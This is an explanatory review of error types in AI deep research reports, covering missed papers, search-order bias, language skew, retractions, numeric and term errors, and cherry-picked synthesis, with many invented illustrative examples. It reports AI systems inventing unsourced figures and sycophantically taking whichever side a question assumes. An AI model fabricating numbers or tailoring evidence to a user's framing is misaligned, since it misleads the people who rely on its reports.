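Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, took 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models and recorded 3,815 papers that the surveys' authors had cited and sorted into categories, an average of 53 per survey. In November and December 2025 they gave the title of each survey to seven deep research systems and asked them to find the relevant papers. With E for the experts' papers and R for the papers a system listed,

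recall = |E ∩ R| / |E| and precision = |E ∩ R| / |R|.

OpenAI's system, running on o3, had the highest recall at 20.92%. Gemini reached 15.23% and Grok 12.82%, and the other four were below 7%. The instructions partly explain some of the low scores. The prompt for DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao allowed only papers on arXiv, which ruled out some of the experts' choices, and a template error meant that Gemini's prompt gave the topic of every survey as "LLM alignment".

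Zhang and colleagues later tested three newer models with web search. This time they described the topic in neutral words, because a system given the exact title could look up the survey.

| System | Papers listed per survey | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (first test) | 35.4 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4 | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171.0 | 25.1% | 8.0% |

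The newer models gained little except by listing more papers. Part of o3's low score comes from its short list, since 35 papers could cover at most 67% of the experts' 53. List length doesn't explain Qwen's low score, because Qwen listed more than three times as many papers as the experts and still missed three quarters of theirs.

These figures show that a long list of real, relevant papers is weak evidence of a thorough search. They don't show how many claims the missing papers would have changed, because a survey cites many papers as examples, and other papers could often take their place. Two experts would also choose different papers. There is no human score for comparison, because Zhang and colleagues tested people only on organising the papers, not on finding them. All the main surveys are also about AI.

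### How early results steer a search

If the first pages a system reads all favour one side, it may search for more evidence for that side and stop before it finds a counterexample. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by changing only the order of a fixed set of documents.

They gave each document a score Y between −1 and 1 for how strongly it supports one side or the other. For a pool of N documents, of which the system reads n,

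pool average = (Y₁ + … + Y_N) / N and average read = (sum of Y over the documents read) / n.

Suppose ten trials have tested later school starts. Six found a benefit (scored +1) and four found harm (−1), so the average score is 0.2, a weak lean towards benefit. A system that reads only four of the favourable trials gets an average of 1, and can then write a one-sided report in which every citation is correct.

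Xiao and colleagues ran an open-source deep research agent on 36 debatable claims, with documents for and against each. After the agent had read two documents, their average stance score differed by 0.58 between runs that ranked supporting documents first and runs that ranked opposing ones first. In 49% of runs, this average fell into a different category (positive, neutral or negative) from the average for the whole pool. On 200 medical questions, with two small models that read up to four studies each, the difference was 0.24. The effect is probably smaller in normal use, because these orders were deliberately extreme and a commercial system reads far more than four documents. The scores also don't measure the stance of what the agent wrote.

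Xiao and colleagues propose a correction. A model first predicts the score of every document in the pool. Each document that the agent reads then adjusts the average prediction, and it counts for more if the agent was unlikely to reach it:

estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × Σ (actual score − predicted score) / (N × p × s).

Here K is the maximum number of rounds, p is the chance that the agent would pick that document, and s is the chance that the search would last that long. The final method, which damps this adjustment, cut the average error on the debatable claims from 0.573 to 0.229. The predictions alone gave 0.240, so nearly all the improvement came from estimating what the unread documents contained. The method needs a record of the agent's probabilities and a complete list of the available documents, which nobody has for the open web.

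Exposing a system to counter-evidence may not be enough to prevent errors. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in small artificial worlds of short documents. Agents that opened more counter-evidence did not necessarily answer more accurately. The order of the early evidence also affected answers more when agents searched for themselves than when they received all the evidence at once.

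### Language, country and publisher

Much of the skew in what systems read comes from language. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) reports that multilingual systems tend to cite English documents even when documents in other languages are more relevant.

Relying on English sources for news in other languages can lead to wrong answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 test in which six chatbots answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day news from six regional BBC services. Accuracy was 79% for Hindi and 89% to 91% for the other services. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, but they often used English sources that gave different details of the story. They cited English Wikipedia more than any single Hindi news outlet, although Hindi outlets together may have supplied more citations. Across all languages,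 over 70% of errors came from failing to find the right source. Many of these cases resemble contextual mismatch, because the chatbot had found an article on the right subject but about a different event.

Health questions show a similar pattern. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) recorded 15,942 citations that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview gave in answers about mental health in June and July 2026. Ten websites supplied 43.6% of the citations for English questions. Any gap in those sites will recur in many answers, though the concentration isn't itself an error if the sites are good. Commercial health sites supplied 33.7% of citations on medication, their largest share for any kind of question.

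For questions in Spanish, only 11.3% of citations led to web domains of Spanish-speaking countries. Many of the rest led to Spanish pages on US government sites, and counting such pages raised the share to 46.2%. A US page may describe the symptoms of depression well for a reader in Peru, but it is a poor guide to crisis services there. Some of this pattern may reflect where the research team asked the questions, since most of its members work in Boston. The study used only three questions in each language other than English and tested ordinary search products, not deep research systems.

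Systems also favour particular publishers. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that the news outlets cited by each AI search system it examined leaned politically left, although the systems generally preferred high-quality outlets. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 agent models and found that they preferred items from certain sources even when other items met the same requirements. Prompting the agents to reconsider their assumptions about sources reduced this preference.

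Users' own preferences can also bias which sources an agent cites. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), researchers added a preferred news publisher to an agent's memory, the notes it keeps about its user. This raised the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three citations by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 for right-leaning ones. For GPT-6 Astra, the chance for a right-leaning publisher rose from 24% to 78%. The user asked for this and may be happy with it, but a colleague who receives the finished report can't tell that a stored preference affected which sources it cited.

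### Retracted papers

Retraction is the easiest of these problems to study because public databases list retracted papers. A retraction removes a paper's support for a claim but does not show that the claim is false. If nothing else supports the claim, the right verdict is "inconclusive".

Language models can't reliably identify retracted papers from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three openly available models, with no web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. The models failed to identify 82% to 88% of them as retracted. They did much better on three papers in a comparison set that had "RETRACTED" in the title, identifying them as retracted in eight of nine answers. A system therefore has a good chance of noticing a retraction if it opens the journal's current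 page, but very little chance if it reads an old copy or a stored abstract.

Products with search have often missed retractions too. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then whether and why the journal had retracted it. Depending on the tool, the overviews and article lists included 13% to 53% of the retracted papers without a warning. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers, the most of any tool. Three tools designed for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any paper. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may search fixed databases that miss recent retractions. They marked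 strictly, counting an answer as wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction.

MIT Technology Review ran a similar test in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers. According to its article, which the blog beSpacific reposted, Consensus referred to 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to 5, all without noting the retractions. Some of the companies have since added retraction data.

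Low counts in such tests can be misleading. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked ChatGPT, Grok 3 and DeepSeek one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT's answers drew on retracted papers in 74 cases, Grok 3's in 53 and DeepSeek's in one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which paper a question was about. DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers only because it didn't find them.

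Some tools do warn about retractions, but readers can still miss the warning. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* describes a test in which several tools, including the deep research modes of general chatbots, flagged the retraction of a well-publicised paper. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a case in which Elicit linked to a PDF with a retraction stamp on every page, but someone who read only the tool's summary table could have missed the stamp. The library recommends that tools check several retraction databases automatically.

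No database lists papers that are merely out of date. Nobody has reason to retract the 2011 study behind the disputed claim about ADHD medication, and only a search for newer work would have found the 2024 study that cast doubt on it.

### When an omission matters

No report can cite every relevant paper, and few readers would want it to. Qwen's list of 171 papers included about 13 of the experts' 53, only two more than o3's list of 35. Counting omissions is therefore a poor way to judge a report, and it is more useful to ask how an omission affects a claim.

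Huang and colleagues' definition of a supported claim already covers the clearest cases, because it requires that no equally credible source contradict any part of the claim. It doesn't cover true statements that mislead. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. One example is the statement that electronic gadgets are mandatory for a census, which leaves out that the government will provide them. For a research report the intention makes no difference, since the reader comes away with the same wrong idea. Together, the two definitions suggest a test:

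1. Judge the claim on the evidence that the report cites, and again with the omitted evidence added. If the verdict falls from supported to inconclusive or contradictory, the omission has hidden a false or unproven claim.
2. If the verdict stays the same, ask whether the omitted evidence would change a careful reader's answer to the user's question. If so, the claim is true but misleading.
3. If neither changes, the omission only makes the report thinner.

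In the school example, the missing forty-school trial contradicts any claim that the extra sleep lasts. The sentence about the four schools is still true, but it misleads because the user asked whether later starts are good for teenagers, and the missing trial is directly relevant to that question. If the system had instead missed a fifth school with a gain of 16 minutes, the report would only be less complete.

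The omitted evidence has to be at least as credible as the evidence cited, or a blog post could overturn a good trial. It also has to be judged as a whole, because biased sampling usually causes errors through the combined effect of many omissions. For example, leaving out all of twenty foreign studies reverses the conclusion even though no single one of them may change it. A claim refuted by a study the system could not have found is still false, but C-CP covers only accessible evidence.

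DeepFact's checkers would record only the first of these outcomes, because they treat a true but misleading sentence as supported. Published counts of omission errors that rely on this method will therefore be too low.

Reviewers may also disagree about what would change a careful reader's mind. Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same details from consultations. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.18. With written criteria, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of details.

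The test can show that a known omission matters, but it can't rule out important omissions that nobody has noticed. The best available substitute is to search, in the languages of the countries concerned, for evidence against the claims the report most depends on. At DeepFact-Eval's rate, checking the twenty most important claims would cost about $23.

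## Distorted numbers, swapped terms and mismatched comparisons

A system can find the right study and still misreport it. Huang and colleagues list nine types of analysis error, four of which change the content of a finding. Numeric Distortion (A-N1) misrepresents a count, percentage, mean or confidence interval (a range of plausible values around an estimate). Semantic/Entity Swap (A-S1) replaces a term with a similar one that means something else, such as reporting a system's "faithfulness" when the study measured only its F1 score. Temporal Misalignment (A-T1) compares data from incompatible periods. Over-Aggregation (A-O1) combines incompatible measures or tasks into a single number.

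This table gives an invented pair of sentences for each type. The figures on sleep come from the earlier example of four Norwegian schools.

| Type | Principle violated | Right | Wrong | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-N1 | Numerical fidelity | "Absence fell from 8% to 6%." | "Absence fell by 2%." | Recalculate the figure from the source's numbers |
| A-S1 | Semantic fidelity | "Pupils slept 18 minutes longer." | "Pupils spent 18 more minutes in bed." | Look up what the study measured, and in whom |
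| A-T1 | Temporal alignment | "In 2024, absence was 6% in Oslo and 7% in Bergen." | "Absence is lower in Oslo (6% in 2024) than in Bergen (9% in 2021)." | Find the dates of both figures and ask what changed in between |
| A-O1 | Aggregation soundness | "Sleep rose by 4.2% and marks did not change." | "Pupils improved by 2.1% across sleep and marks." | Split the number into its parts and compare their units |

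### A planted error about resistance genes

One of the errors that Huang and colleagues planted concerns antibiotic resistance genes (ARGs) in farm soil. To compare soils, researchers count the copies of a resistance gene and divide by the copies of the 16S gene, which every bacterium carries. The original sentence gave a ratio of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, or "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells". The planted version said that 0.1% to 0.3% of 16S genes carry an ARG, or one in every 300 cells. The figure per cell is therefore too high by a factor of

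(1/300) ÷ (1/1,000) ≈ 3.3.

Huang and colleagues describe the inflation as roughly threefold, but the bottom of the range changed far more.

| | Original | Planted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 times |
| Top of the range | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 times |
| Per cell | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 3.3 times |

The planted sentence also contains a swap. The original sentence compared the numbers of two separate genes, but the planted one gives the share of 16S genes that "carry" a resistance gene, which makes no biological sense.

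The original sentence also has problems. A ratio of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ means one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, but the report put only the top of that range into words. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is one in 10,000. A reader who skips the exponents will overestimate the figure for the cleanest soils a hundredfold.

It also slides from genes to cells. Many bacteria have several copies of the 16S gene, so with k copies in an average cell,

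ARGs per cell = k × ARGs per 16S copy.

"One per 1,000 cells" matches the top of the range only if k is 1. If k is 3.3, the top of the range is one ARG per 300 cells, the same as the planted figure. The planted sentence still misreports the source, because its percentages describe the 16S ratio before any conversion. But the one-per-300 figure, which looks like the most obvious error, could be a fair estimate for heavily affected soil.

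Huang and colleagues had to confirm that each change introduced an error, which is much quicker than checking the whole sentence. This check doesn't establish that the original sentence was right, which affects how far one can trust planted errors as a test.

### Percentages and the words around them

Percentages are easy to distort because a change in one can be expressed in two ways. If a share goes from p₁ to p₂,

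change in percentage points = p₂ − p₁ and relative change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁.

Suppose a tax rate falls from 24.6% to 21.6%. It has fallen by 3.0 percentage points, or 12.2% (3.0 / 24.6). A report that says it "fell by 3%" implies a new rate of 23.9%, and one that says it "fell by 12.2 percentage points" implies 12.4%.

The two percentages come from a test question in the work of Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, a program that checks financial answers. The test's answer key counted "−3.0" as wrong, although the reference answer described exactly that fall. Without a unit, −3.0 is right in points and wrong in per cent. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark of questions about company filings, groups percentage-point errors with rounding as "minor but relevant". That seems too lenient when the two readings differ by a factor of four. (Quoting a large relative gain on a tiny baseline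 is a different fault, which DeepFact's scheme puts under generalisation.)

A percentage also depends on its denominator. Someone asked an AI agent how significant one division of Caterpillar, the machinery maker, was to the company. The agent divided the division's revenue by the company's total revenue and got 19.1%. Guan and colleagues give 17.5% as the right answer, because the division should be compared with the combined revenue of all reportable segments. The agent had retrieved both totals, and its arithmetic was correct. If it had named the denominator, readers could at least have seen which total it used.

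A report can give the right number but describe it wrongly, an error that a program checking only for matching digits would miss. Another agent correctly calculated that a bank's pension expense would change by −$27 million + $21 million = −$6 million, but reported a $6 million increase. A third found that 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations fell due after more than five years and called this the majority.

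### The right number for the wrong thing

In one error from DeepFact, a swap left the number unchanged. A report on language learners' engagement stated that positive emotions such as hope and enjoyment correlated with higher engagement scores (r = 0.798), while negative emotions such as anxiety reduced participation. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, so 0.798 is a strong association.

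The human checker found the same figure in the study, but there it was the correlation between emotional engagement and "achievement emotions", which the study treated as a single construct. Because the study did not separate positive emotions from negative ones, the figure doesn't show how either kind alone correlates with emotional engagement. The report also widened emotional engagement to engagement in general, and its statement about anxiety had no basis in the study. The checker rated the sentence "contradictory", which is right because the sentence presents these claims as what "the study found".

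*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error "right number, wrong account". The paper collects examples from three AI agents that answered questions about company filings.

| What the agent confused | Agent | Reported | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's shares with those of the whole Point72 group | GPT-6 Astra | 256 | 2,854,645 |
| Exxon's long-term debt due within a year with all its current debt | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4,892 million | $4,955 million |
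| Microsoft's debt in the first quarter with its debt at the end of the fiscal year | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | $7,832 million | $9,227 million |
| Dollars with thousands of dollars | Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.54 million | $542 |

The Exxon figure is 1.3% too low, which few readers would notice, while the Point72 figure is too low by a factor of about 11,000. In DeepFact's scheme, these two errors are swaps and the confusion of units is a Numeric Distortion. The Microsoft error has no obvious category, because Temporal Misalignment covers only comparisons and this answer made none. *Fin-RATE* and *FinSAgent* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about filings, use schemes designed for finance that include a category for any figure from the wrong period.

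Swapping one measure for another can reverse a finding. Guan and colleagues examined an agent that was asked how Walmart's business outside the United States had performed. The agent took its figures from a table of total income before tax instead of the table for continuing operations, and reported a fall of 8.9% when the correct figure was a rise of 65.6%.

A calculation can also use a figure for the wrong object, and the mistake is then no longer visible in the result. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) describes a report by Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research on the market for carbon contact strips, the parts through which electric trains draw current. The report assumed that metro trains replace the strips about six times a year, or once every 100,000 km. That figure came from a 2017 report on high-speed trains. Together, the two assumptions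 imply that a metro train travels 600,000 km a year, or about 1,640 km a day, which would require an average of 68 km/h around the clock, including stops. Multiplying them would have exposed the mistake without further research. The system had also found and cited a 2023 paper on strip wear on a metro line in Guangzhou, but it took no replacement rate from it.

### Comparisons across time and combined scores

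DeepFact's example of Temporal Misalignment compares 2018 and 2024 results on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Any account of progress has to compare old and new figures, but a report makes an error if it credits the difference to, for example, a cleverer design when computing power and training data also changed in those six years.

Fiscal-year labels can also mislead, because years with different labels may cover nearly the same months. Walmart's fiscal 2025 ran from February 2024 to January 2025, so it shares eleven months with Tesla's fiscal 2024, which was the calendar year, and only one with Tesla's fiscal 2025. Guan and colleagues count it as an error that an agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024, but the agent had chosen the better match unless the question asked for years with the same label. A check for this error should therefore compare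 the start and end dates.

Over-Aggregation makes a result depend on choices that the reader can't see. DeepFact's example is a single score that merges accuracy, cost and latency, which is the time a system takes to respond. Suppose system A is 80% accurate and takes 30 seconds, while system B is 70% accurate and takes 10 seconds, and a report subtracts the time from the accuracy:

| Unit of time | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
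|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 80 − 30 = 50 | 70 − 10 = 60 | B |
| Minutes | 80 − 0.5 = 79.5 | 70 − 0.17 = 69.8 | A |

Changing the unit changes the winner, so the score can't be used to tell which system is better. A combined score is defensible if it is based on a real trade-off that is stated, so readers can dispute it. For example, a company might decide that saving a second is worth 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, which gives A a score of 74 and B a score of 68.

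An average can obscure large differences between scores, even when they share a scale. The OPPO team scored Kimi K2, a Chinese model, at 93.5 for reasoning, 82.7 for retrieval and 20.3 for generation, where higher is better. A reader who sees only the average of 65.5 can't tell that the model did badly at writing up what it had found.

### Distorted and invented numbers

In one failure, Kimi K2 was asked for an essay on three well-known investors and wrote, with no apparent source, that Duan Yongping's family fund had earned an audited return of 30.2% a year between 2003 and 2023. That would turn one dollar into about $196 over twenty years. The OPPO team judged the figure "likely fabricated", because detailed results for a private investor are not generally public. Such invented content made up nearly 20% of the failures in the study, according to The Decoder's *AI research agents would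 rather make up facts*.

A distorted number, unlike an invented one, has an original, and a checker who finds it can describe the change, such as one in 1,000 becoming one in 300. Nobody has identified an original for the fund return, but one may exist. If an old interview turned up in which Duan mentioned 20.3% a year, the error would be reclassified as a distortion with two digits transposed. Until then the right verdict is "inconclusive", since no evidence refutes the figure.

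An editor can usually correct a distorted number from the source but has to delete an invented one. Plausibility checks help find both. For example, the same essay claimed that Duan had valued Apple by assuming that 350 million "high-net-worth" Chinese people would each buy a $1,000 phone every 30 months. That number of wealthy people is implausible because it is about a quarter of China's population.

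DeepFact's scheme has no separate type for an invented number, but other schemes separate invention from misreading. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which classifies faults in answers about scientific papers, lists made-up numerical data as a hallucination and puts misread papers in a different group. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a benchmark for financial AI, uses the distinction to grade severity. On its scale of 0 to 5, a mistaken unit can still earn 3 points and fabricated numbers earn 2, but attributing one company's figures to another earns only 1. One argument for scoring swapped figures below invented ones is that they are harder to catch, because they are real and anyone who searches for them will find them.

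### How often numbers go wrong

The most detailed recent measurements come from finance, where official filings provide a reference for each figure. In October 2026 Zhu and colleagues gave three agents 540 questions and a fixed collection of 2,163 documents. A program checked whether each number in the answers matched its source (V = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and whether it referred to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope (B = 1 if so, otherwise 0). Over N numbers,

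rate of right number, wrong account = (1/N) × Σ V(1 − B).

| Agent | Numbers checked | Matched the source | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 14.9% |

The agents rarely miscopied numbers but attached them to the wrong thing several times as often. The check for a match ignores signs and factors of 1,000, so unit errors appear in the last column. That column also includes some correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. The hardest questions asked for the combined shareholding of a group of related firms. On these, each agent matched fewer than half of its numbers to the right thing, and a common mistake was to report one firm's shares as the total.

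These rates depend heavily on the program used to measure them. When Zhu and colleagues fixed bugs in the program, the measured share of Claude's numbers that referred to the right thing rose from 70.8% to 93.8% for the same answers. A financial analyst then reviewed 360 of the claims, and the results suggest that the true figure across the three agents is 88.0%, slightly below the program's 90.6%. The agents had no web access and saw only a few passages per question, so a deep research system might do better or worse.

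In two studies of failed answers, arithmetic was a minor cause. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026) recorded the first error in each of 300 failures from three agent set-ups. Extracting the wrong data accounted for 50.1%, using the wrong time window for 10.2%, unit conversion for 7.6% and calculation for only 2.6%. Guan and colleagues analysed 190 wrong answers from agents built on five models. They attributed 76.3% to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and 1.1% to arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. A language model sorted these 190 answers and no human validated the results, so the exact shares are less reliable than the broad pattern.

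Low error rates per claim can still affect many reports. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, checked 77,272 claims in 1,440 AI-written memos. Their sources refuted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim. With about 54 claims in each memo and errors that fell independently, the share of affected memos would be

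1 − (1 − 0.0117)⁵⁴ ≈ 47% to 1 − (1 − 0.0177)⁵⁴ ≈ 62%.

The observed share is lower, which suggests that errors cluster in certain memos. A reader who finds one mistake has reason to check the rest of that memo more carefully. The count covers only refuted claims, not unresolved ones.

Evidence from medicine is more limited. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT and Gemini drafted updates to a guideline on a type of lymphoma. GPT took the wrong data from a study 15 times. Gemini reported 20 of 23 study end points correctly (87%), and GPT reported 16 of 26 correctly (62%). With so few end points, chance could explain much of the difference.

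*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by having them rewrite 51 published papers from a short summary and the original tables, figures and references. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, averaged more than 10 hallucinations per paper, against about 3 for Codex with GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Serious hallucinations included wrong numbers, invented results and wrong descriptions of methods, but the averages don't separate these kinds. Since the agents had the original tables, a failed search can't explain a wrong result in their papers.

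Human authors make the same mistakes, and a system that reads their work can repeat them. *Stepwise surgical management of rectal foreign bodies*, a review of surgical cases, found that four later publications had misquoted one frequently cited analysis. One of them reported an object's size, 10 cm, as its distance from the anal verge. Another review added up categories that should have stayed separate, and its table listed 168 abdominal operations instead of 98.

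### Checking numbers by program

Because most of these errors involve a period, unit, entity or formula, a program can test for them one at a time. In *FinVerify*, a language model copies each number with a quotation from the source and labels it with its period, unit, scale and entity. Ordinary code then discards any quotation that isn't in the source, compares the labels and repeats the calculation where it can. The code accepts an answer only if every relevant check passes, and abstains if evidence is missing.

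Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on 357 answers, 190 of them wrong. A language model acting as judge accepted 120 of the wrong answers, and FinVerify accepted 21. But FinVerify also rejected 65 correct answers, against 12 for the judge, and abstained on 67. Unlike the judge, FinVerify could read the filing tables behind the answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from its checks.

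The method works best when companies have labelled their figures in machine-readable form. On a set of such filings, it accepted only one of 96 wrong answers. On two sets with only a passage and a table, the answers it accepted were correct 89.0% and 92.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% and 93.1% for the judge. Most sources in a research report are closer to these two sets. The study of emotions and engagement has no machine-readable label on 0.798, so someone has to read the study to find out what that number measures.

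## Cherry-picking and faulty synthesis across sources

A report can state every finding correctly and still make errors when combining them. The other five analysis errors in Huang and colleagues' scheme arise at this point, and the examples in the table are also theirs.

| Type | Principle violated | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry-Picked Synthesis (A-B1) | Balanced synthesis | Selecting supportive evidence and omitting stronger evidence against it | Citing a positive randomised trial and ignoring a meta-analysis that found no effect |
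| Cross-Study Conflation (A-X1) | Study integrity | Blending results from different studies into one story | Saying that one AI method outperforms another when nobody has compared them directly |
| Causal Projection (A-P1) | Causal discipline | Inferring a cause from a correlation, or reversing cause and effect | Saying that looking up documents makes a model invent less, on the basis of observational data |
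| Contradiction Ignorance (A-C1) | Logical coherence | Presenting contradictory findings without resolving them | Quoting studies with opposite trends as if they confirmed each other |
| Chain-of-Thought Leap (A-L1) | Reasoning validity | Introducing an unjustified intermediate premise | Arguing from the premise that large models always know how likely they are to be right |

In observational data, nobody has assigned the people or systems to groups, so the groups may differ in other ways. Cherry-picking differs from Omitted Counter-Evidence, a collection error, only in that the system had found the contrary evidence. Readers can rarely tell from the report alone whether it had.

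### Four studies and five faults

Suppose a user asks whether pupils get better marks when school starts later, and a system finds four studies, all invented for this example. Half the pupils in each study started late. In Leeds and Utrecht, researchers compared schools that already started late with schools that didn't. In Turku and Porto, a lottery decided which pupils started late. The last two columns give the difference in marks, out of 100, between late starters and the others.

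| Study | Late start | Pupils | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds (existing schools) | 9:30 | 400 | +3 | +1 to +5 |
| Utrecht (existing schools) | 9:00 | 400 | +2 | 0 to +4 |
| Turku (lottery) | 9:00 | 1,600 | −2 | −3 to −1 |
| Porto (lottery) | 9:00 | 1,600 | −1 | −2 to 0 |

The intervals assume that pupils' marks are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 points. With n pupils, the interval is the difference ± 1.96 × 20/√n.

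If every pupil counts equally, the average over all four studies is

(400 × 3 + 400 × 2 − 1,600 × 2 − 1,600 × 1) / 4,000 = −0.7.

A report that uses only Leeds and Utrecht gets

(400 × 3 + 400 × 2) / 800 = +2.5.

Using only Leeds and Utrecht reverses the conclusion. Neither interval includes zero (−1.3 to −0.1 for all four studies, +1.1 to +3.9 for the two), so the selective result looks as solid as the full one. Of the six possible pairs of studies, this is the only one with a positive average, so a system that picked two studies at random would get a positive answer one time in six.

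The figure of −0.7 is also a poor summary, because the results of the two kinds of study differ by far more than chance would explain. A fair report gives their results separately: "In two lottery trials with 3,200 pupils, later starts lowered marks by about 1.5 points out of 100. In two smaller studies, pupils at schools that already started late had marks about 2.5 points higher, but those schools may differ in other ways, such as parents' income."

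Each of the following passages begins with accurate statements about single studies.

| Fault | Passage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A-B1 | "Late starters scored 3 points higher in Leeds and 2 points higher in Utrecht. Across the research, late starters get better marks." | The passage omits the two larger and better studies |
| A-X1 | "The difference was 3 points in Leeds, where school started at 9:30, and 2 points in Utrecht, where it started at 9:00. A 9:30 start is therefore better than a 9:00 start." | No study compared the two times |
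| A-P1 | "Pupils at late-starting schools in Leeds scored 3 points higher. Moving the start of the day would therefore raise marks." | Late-starting schools may have had stronger pupils to begin with |
| A-C1 | "The Leeds study found a difference of 3 points, and the Turku trial found a difference of 2 points. The two studies confirm each other." | The differences have opposite signs |
| A-L1 | "Pupils in Turku slept 15 minutes longer. Since extra sleep improves marks, later starts improve marks." | The premise has no support, and marks fell in the same trial |

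The comparison between the 9:30 and 9:00 starts would be weak even if the two cities were alike. The results differ by 1 point, with an interval of −1.8 to +3.8, so the 9:00 start could easily be the better one.

Checking each citation would find no errors in the sentences about single studies. The error is in the conclusion, which often has no citation because no single source contains it. Cherry-picking can mislead even without a stated conclusion, because a reader given only the results from Leeds and Utrecht will draw the wrong inference.

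### How often answers take one side

Huang and colleagues don't say how often each type occurred in their reports, so evidence of frequency has to come from studies that measure something similar. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 168 debate questions to AI search products and deep research systems in August 2025. The questions came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. Many of the questions assume an answer, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

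A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each statement as for the view assumed in the question, against it or neutral. An answer counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against. A language model also rated how confident each answer sounded, from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated at 0.72 with those of human annotators on 100 answers. An answer counts as overconfident if it is one-sided and has a confidence rating of 5.

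| Deep research system | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Deep research modes did somewhat better than ordinary search. GPT-5 with plain web search was one-sided on 69.7% of the questions, and Perplexity's search product on more than 83%. The low rates of overconfidence are only partly reassuring, because cautious answers could still be one-sided. Copilot took one side in nearly every answer, though never in the most confident tone, so its readers got cautious wording without the opposing evidence that would have justified it.

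These rates measure how often answers are one-sided, which is different from how often systems cherry-pick evidence. If all the good evidence favours one side, a correct answer may count as one-sided. But an answer with thirty statements for a view and one against it counts as balanced. In the school example, a report could spend a page on Leeds and Utrecht, mention Porto in half a sentence and pass. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the system had found any opposing evidence.

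Asking a question in two opposite ways gives better evidence of bias. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues describe GPT-5's deep research mode giving a one-sided answer to each of two opposite versions of a debate question. The evidence can't strongly favour both sides, so the wording of the question must have influenced which evidence the model selected. The researchers see this as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user.

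*DeepTRACE* also measures how well the systems use their sources. For every statement and every listed source, the program records whether the statement cites the source (C = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and whether the source supports the statement (F = 1 if so, otherwise 0). Adding up over all pairs,

citation accuracy = Σ(C × F) / ΣC and citation thoroughness = Σ(C × F) / ΣF.

Accuracy is the share of a report's citations that support its claims. Thoroughness is the share of the available support that the report cites, so a low score means readers can't see how many sources agree. Among the deep research systems, GPT-5 had the highest accuracy (79.1%) and Gemini the lowest. The paper gives Gemini's figure as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. Thoroughness ranged from 9.1% for Perplexity to 87.5% for GPT-5.

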